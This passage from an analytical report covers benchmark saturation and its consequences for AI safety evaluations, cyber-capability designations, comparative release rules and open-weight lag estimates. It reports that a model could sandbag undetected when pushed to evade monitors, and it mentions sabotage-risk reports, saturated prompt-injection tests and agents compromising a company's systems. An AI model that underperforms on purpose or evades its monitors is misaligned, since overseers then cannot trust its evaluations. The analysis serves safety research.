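| Combined scale | Which model is ahead on average across many benchmarks? | Years, if researchers keep adding hard benchmarks |
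| Cost, time and reliability | Which model does a job that both can do more cheaply, quickly or dependably? | Until the remaining differences no longer matter |
| Graded real work | Whose work would an employer accept? | Until the models meet the standard on most tasks |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 show why evaluators need to decide what they want to know before they compare models. The two roughly tie on the ECI. Astra is far cheaper on Agents' Last Exam at the settings OpenAI chose, and Fable is ahead on Epoch AI's own work. A company with many routine tasks might reasonably choose Astra, and a research group that wants help with planning might choose Fable. None of these three results is much use for judging which model could do more damage in the hands of a skilled attacker. A set of new, hard exploits would be a better test of that.

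The estimate that harder tests will last months is based on recent experience. ExploitBench lasted less than five months, and Zero Energy's success rate did not distinguish the best models even at its first use. ExploitGym may last somewhat longer, although Astra's score there is already about two thirds of what is probably attainable. Replacing the tasks regularly, as OpenAI did with recent browser vulnerabilities, avoids some of this saturation, but it makes new scores harder to compare with old ones unless testers rerun some of the older models.

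A combined scale also depends on those repeated runs. A new benchmark's difficulty on the scale has to be estimated from the scores of models whose capability is already known from other tests. If developers report only their newest models on it, the link to earlier results becomes weak, and an error in one model's score can shift the whole top of the scale.

Cost and completion time can still distinguish models after they all reach a 100% success rate, but eventually the differences become too small to matter. Few companies would choose a model because it completes a task for two cents instead of three, unless they had millions of such tasks. A lower cost also shows only that a new model is more efficient at something its predecessor could already do, so it is weak evidence about what else the new model could do.

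Some tasks are already too easy for hand grading to separate models. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from their study because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. As more tasks become this easy, graders could compare two models' results side by side instead of judging whether each is good enough. Hand grading would then stay useful for longer, provided graders can still tell which of two very good pieces of work is better.

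## Consequences for safety testing and for estimates of who is ahead

A company that buys the weaker of two models can switch to the other a month later. Safety decisions are harder to reverse, and they often depend on whether a model has some dangerous ability at all. A test that every model fails can't rank the models, but it can be very useful for checking whether they have such an ability. Once every model passes, the test is of little use for either purpose.

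### Ruling an ability out

If almost any model with a certain dangerous ability would pass a test, and most models without it would fail, then a model that fails probably lacks the ability. Passing shows that a model has at least the skill the test measures, which may be far short of the dangerous ability.

Kestrel's developer, for example, sees a 20% chance that the model has the ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 95% of the time, and a model without it 10% of the time. If Kestrel fails, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it has the ability:

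$$\frac{0.2\times 0.05}{0.2\times 0.05+0.8\times 0.90}\approx 1.4\%.$$

If Kestrel passes the test, the probability that it has the dangerous ability rises from 20% to 70%. If the test becomes saturated, and models without the ability also pass it 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 21%.

Testing an early checkpoint makes a failure less informative. If the testers' version would pass only 60% of the time even when the released model has the ability, a failure on the original test lowers the probability that the released model has it from 20% to 10%, instead of to 1.4%. A small token budget or a model's refusal to do the task can have the same effect.

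This is why OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, calls for tests with the highest settings, the best available scaffold and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In tests where OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the company found that the model could sandbag without being detected.

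OpenAI's biology tests for Astra, for example, can still provide evidence that the model lacks an ability. OpenAI's framework has two levels of danger: a High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while a Critical model creates a new kind of threat, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI uses four prediction tasks as proxies for abilities of this kind and sets a threshold for each task.

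| Task | Threshold | Astra's best result | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which variants of a viral shell will assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Ranking how well bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Predicting mutations in viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | not given |

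Astra scored below every threshold, and a better model would have room to score higher. The thresholds are the weak point, because three of them draw on a survey of 14 outside experts and OpenAI acknowledges that they are difficult to set. If a dangerous model might score only 0.50 on the first task, Astra's 0.528 doesn't rule out that Astra is dangerous.

A very low score can also indicate a problem with the test. In a task that OpenAI has since retired, the model saw five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target. Astra scored 0% and Sol 7.6%, far below the 30% threshold. But if a correct answer meant naming that one protein, random guessing would have scored about 20%, so the low scores probably reflect how the models answered more than what they knew.

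### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests stopped ruling out the Critical level in August 2026. A model meets that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a high-level goal.

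Astra was still unreleased on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in the model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had placed earlier models, including Sol, at the High level. Astra's results were too strong for OpenAI to treat them as evidence that the model couldn't do what the definition describes, but OpenAI wasn't yet claiming that it could.

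The automated tests couldn't settle the question. OpenAI had used its internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench to assess the High level, but retired both because they were saturated. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench couldn't establish that it had reached the Critical level either, because that benchmark uses known vulnerabilities in a JavaScript engine rather than unknown ones in a complete browser. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability described but got full code execution with a different one it recalled.

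OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level. The most relevant evidence came from tests in which Astra attacked real software while experts supervised it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system and gained full control within 12 hours.

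These results are direct evidence of a dangerous ability, but they cover only two targets, and the definition requires "many". Irregular's tests also uncovered new vulnerabilities in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The designation therefore required some judgement about how much evidence was enough.

OpenAI was right to act in August without waiting for this evidence, because waiting risked much more harm than acting early. If Astra had turned out to be below the Critical level, OpenAI would have lost some time and annoyed some users, since the safeguards can interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Waiting for proof would have left a model that can break into well-protected systems under weaker controls for weeks.

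### When the tests no longer rule anything out

A developer in this position can assume the model has the ability and protect it accordingly. OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly, strengthened protection of Astra's weights and paused work that didn't meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

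The written framework is stricter. At the Critical level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it was still only planning the update. It had paused some training for two weeks, partly because agents running ExploitGym had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an incident that didn't involve Astra. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and released Astra on 3 September. Whether this followed the framework depends on whether the new controls meet a Critical standard, which the 2025 text doesn't define.

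Anthropic has responded to a similar problem by changing the kind of argument it makes. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but warned that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 could sabotage its work and how the company limits that risk. A developer can make this kind of argument even about a very capable model if it can show that the model is unlikely to misbehave or that somebody would catch it if it did.

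But tests of safeguards can become saturated too. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models do so well on them. Astra scored 99.99% on another test, which measures whether a model keeps to its developer's instructions when users try to override them. A more robust model could hardly score higher, so the test can't show whether the next model's safeguards have improved.

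Harder capability tests would also help, but they may not last. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents, with additional training and help from human experts, had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He wants tests that resemble real production systems and record how much effort an attack takes (Axios, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). Armadin sells this kind of testing, so Slater has an interest in the conclusion, but OpenAI's retired tests also support it.

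### Rules that compare a model with earlier ones

Developers don't repeat every assessment for every release. Under three sets of rules, one from the European Union and two from developers, the need for further assessment depends on a model's similarity to earlier models or the size of a change.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety rules apply only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The *Safety & Security Chapter* lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have gone through a full risk assessment.

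OpenAI's rule is in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said in May was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's rule is in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Rule | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Benchmark scores "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model | The developer can skip independent outside evaluation if the other conditions also hold |
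| OpenAI | "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability" | The model goes through the automated tests for dangerous abilities |
| Anthropic | A public release that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks the company has publicly analysed | Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis |

Under the EU Code, a developer could treat a stronger model as similar to the reference model if both score near the ceiling of a saturated benchmark. The difference in scores could look negligible even if the new model would do far better on harder tasks. The Code partly guards against this by requiring that the benchmarks be "state-of-the-art", that the developer allow for measurement error, and that there be no known difference that would materially increase the risk. But no condition explicitly requires the benchmark to have room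 for a higher score.

The Code also doesn't set a numerical threshold for "negligible". If both models solve 90 of 100 tasks and the developer compares only the totals, the new model could be about 7 points better at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a gap of more than 2 points, the developer would need about 1,200 tasks. The Code allows "light-weight" benchmarks, many of which probably have far fewer tasks.

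Another possible weakness is that small increases could add up over several releases, each similar to the last. The Code seems to guard against this by requiring a newer reference model to have completed the full risk assessment. It doesn't state outright whether an assessment that skipped the outside evaluation would count.

OpenAI's rule for incremental updates is circular, because a developer can find an unexpected increase in capability only by testing for it. A developer that uses a saturated test as a quick check may never discover that the full set of tests is necessary. The framework also relaxes the rules for models that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning or shrinking an earlier one, but only if the earlier model was below the High level, so an updated Astra wouldn't qualify in cybersecurity. Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release publicly is covered anyway, so the circularity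 matters mostly for smaller updates.

Saturation is less dangerous once OpenAI runs the full tests, because each test has a fixed threshold that suggests when a model may have reached a danger level. A model at the ceiling of a saturated test will normally be above that threshold, so the result can't rule out the danger. Saturation is riskier when a developer compares a new model with an earlier one, because two models at the ceiling look alike and the developer may conclude that the new one needs less testing.

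Anthropic's rule is a comparison, but the policy doesn't specify a test or a number for "significantly", and Anthropic makes the decision itself. Every three to six months it also publishes a general risk report on all its publicly available models, so a model that doesn't trigger a separate analysis would still appear in the next report. But Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, and models can look similar because the tests are too easy.

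The EU Code has the clearest rules for changes after testing. In comparisons, "model" means a single version, so a developer can't present an early checkpoint's score as the release's. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety case, for example through further post-training, it must update its report and finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The Code also lists evidence that earlier evaluations were inaccurate as a reason for an update, so a developer could have to update its report if an important test turns out to have been saturated.

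OpenAI's framework covers updated deployments as well as new ones, and its tests are supposed to reflect the version that OpenAI plans to deploy. It doesn't specify how large a late change must be before OpenAI has to repeat the tests. Anthropic's general reports describe its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. A later change could go months without a fresh analysis if Anthropic didn't consider it significant.

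### Reusing earlier results

There are strong practical reasons to reuse results. The EU Code suggests that evaluators should usually have at least 20 business days. OpenAI released Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, so a full evaluation of each would take more than a third of the time between releases. A lab might also release many smaller updates, and if outside experts had to examine every one, they would have less time for models with new abilities.

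Many changes are also too small to affect the conclusion. On the protein mutation task, the score rose by 0.10 between Sol and Astra, and Astra is still 0.20 below the threshold. A minor update to Astra is unlikely to close that gap, so OpenAI could reasonably carry the result over. Doing so for a new generation would be less reasonable, because it might close half of the gap or more.

The case against reusing evaluations is that a change that looks small can greatly affect one ability, as Olmo 3.1's extra training did with instruction following. The developer also has a commercial reason to call an update small. Under the EU Code, a model that qualifies as similar is exempt from independent evaluation, so outsiders are least likely to check a model when the developer's claim of similarity matters most. A short outside test of that claim would cost much less than a full evaluation and remove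 much of this problem.

Reusing a finding that a model is dangerous is safer than reusing a finding that it isn't. If OpenAI gave a successor to Astra the same strict protections without repeating the hacking tests, skipping those tests would at worst lead to unnecessary caution. OpenAI would still have to retest the safeguards, because further training can weaken a model's refusals.

Applying an earlier model's safety finding to a new model makes sense only if the earlier tests ruled out some dangerous capability. If the earlier model scored at the ceiling of a test, showing that the new model is similar doesn't put an upper limit on what either can do.

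### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Closed models such as Astra run on their developer's systems, so the developer can monitor users and withdraw access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and keep a copy. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore how long defenders have before attackers can use similar abilities without those controls.

In July 2026, AISI estimated how far open-weight models were behind closed ones by matching each open-weight model to an older closed model with similar results and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so it was about four months behind. On AISI's cyber ranges, it was closer to Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of almost seven months.

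AISI had found gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months. This doesn't show that the gap had widened since July, because the two organisations used different tests and AISI's estimates already reached almost seven months.

Saturation can make such a gap look smaller. Suppose closed models gain one unit of ability every two months, and a new open-weight model is as good as the closed model from eight months ago. On an easy test, the scores might look like this:

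| Model | Ability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| New open-weight model | 4 | 98.2% |
| Closed model from 8 months ago | 4 | 98.2% |
| Closed model from 6 months ago | 5 | 99.3% |
| Closed model from 4 months ago | 6 | 99.8% |
| Closed model from 2 months ago | 7 | 99.9% |

With only 70 tasks, an analyst couldn't reliably tell any of these models apart. If the analyst picked the newest closed model with a similar score, the gap would appear to be two months instead of eight. Picking the oldest could make the gap look too large. Using the score of an early checkpoint can also make the gap look too small. If an open-weight model had matched the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it would have seemed to catch up with the April release when it had only matched a weaker version.

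AISI's results appear to fit this pattern, since the gap was smaller on the short tasks than on the longer, harder ranges. Another possible explanation is that GLM-5.2 really is better at individual hacking skills than at planning and carrying out a long attack. AISI can't tell whether a model gets stuck on a range because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long task going.

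The difference between four and seven months may also be less meaningful than it looks. AISI can only match GLM-5.2 to existing models, and Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were consecutive versions of Anthropic's largest model. A modest change in GLM-5.2's relative performance could change which of the two it matches and shift the estimate by about three months. AISI also considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

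Some of the results count against saturation. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, whereas saturation should have hidden more of a difference on easier tasks than on harder ones. But only eight of the 70 tasks were at the expert level. With five attempts at each, the standard error of a difference between two models could be as large as 11 points, so AISI could have missed a substantial gap there. AISI also found the same matches when it used its full set of 96 tasks and raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million. This makes it less likely that the choice of tasks or the lower limit explains the result, but a higher limit also makes tasks easier, so this check can't rule out saturation.

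AISI could test this by giving the same models harder short tasks that need the same skills. If the gap grew with difficulty while task length stayed the same, saturation would be a good explanation. If the gap stayed at four months on the harder short tasks and grew only with task length, GLM-5.2 would probably be weaker at sustained work.

AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't try to get the most out of them. They were also much cheaper to run. A range attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would narrow the practical gap on attacks that V4-Pro occasionally completes, but they wouldn't help with a step that the model can't do at all.

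The size of this gap is also weak evidence about the size of the next one. GLM-5.2 matched closed models that predate the large improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those improvements. If repeating them takes longer than the previous step did, the gap will widen even if open-weight models keep improving at the same speed.

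### Safety rules that depend on who is ahead

Estimates of which model is ahead can also change what developers have to do. Anthropic's policy commits it to delaying development or release as needed if it is about to have a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, so a misleading tie on a saturated benchmark could lead it to end a delay too early.

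OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. OpenAI has to confirm this rigorously, announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. If an open-weight model matched Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, that wouldn't rigorously confirm that the model was at the Critical level, because the same score didn't establish that Astra was.

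Similarly, the EU Code doesn't require a developer to follow its rules for protecting a model's weights from theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense when the difference is real, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But near the ceiling of a test, chance could put a stronger closed model slightly behind an open-weight one. If its developer relaxed security because of that result and someone stole the weights, correcting the scores later would not reverse the theft.
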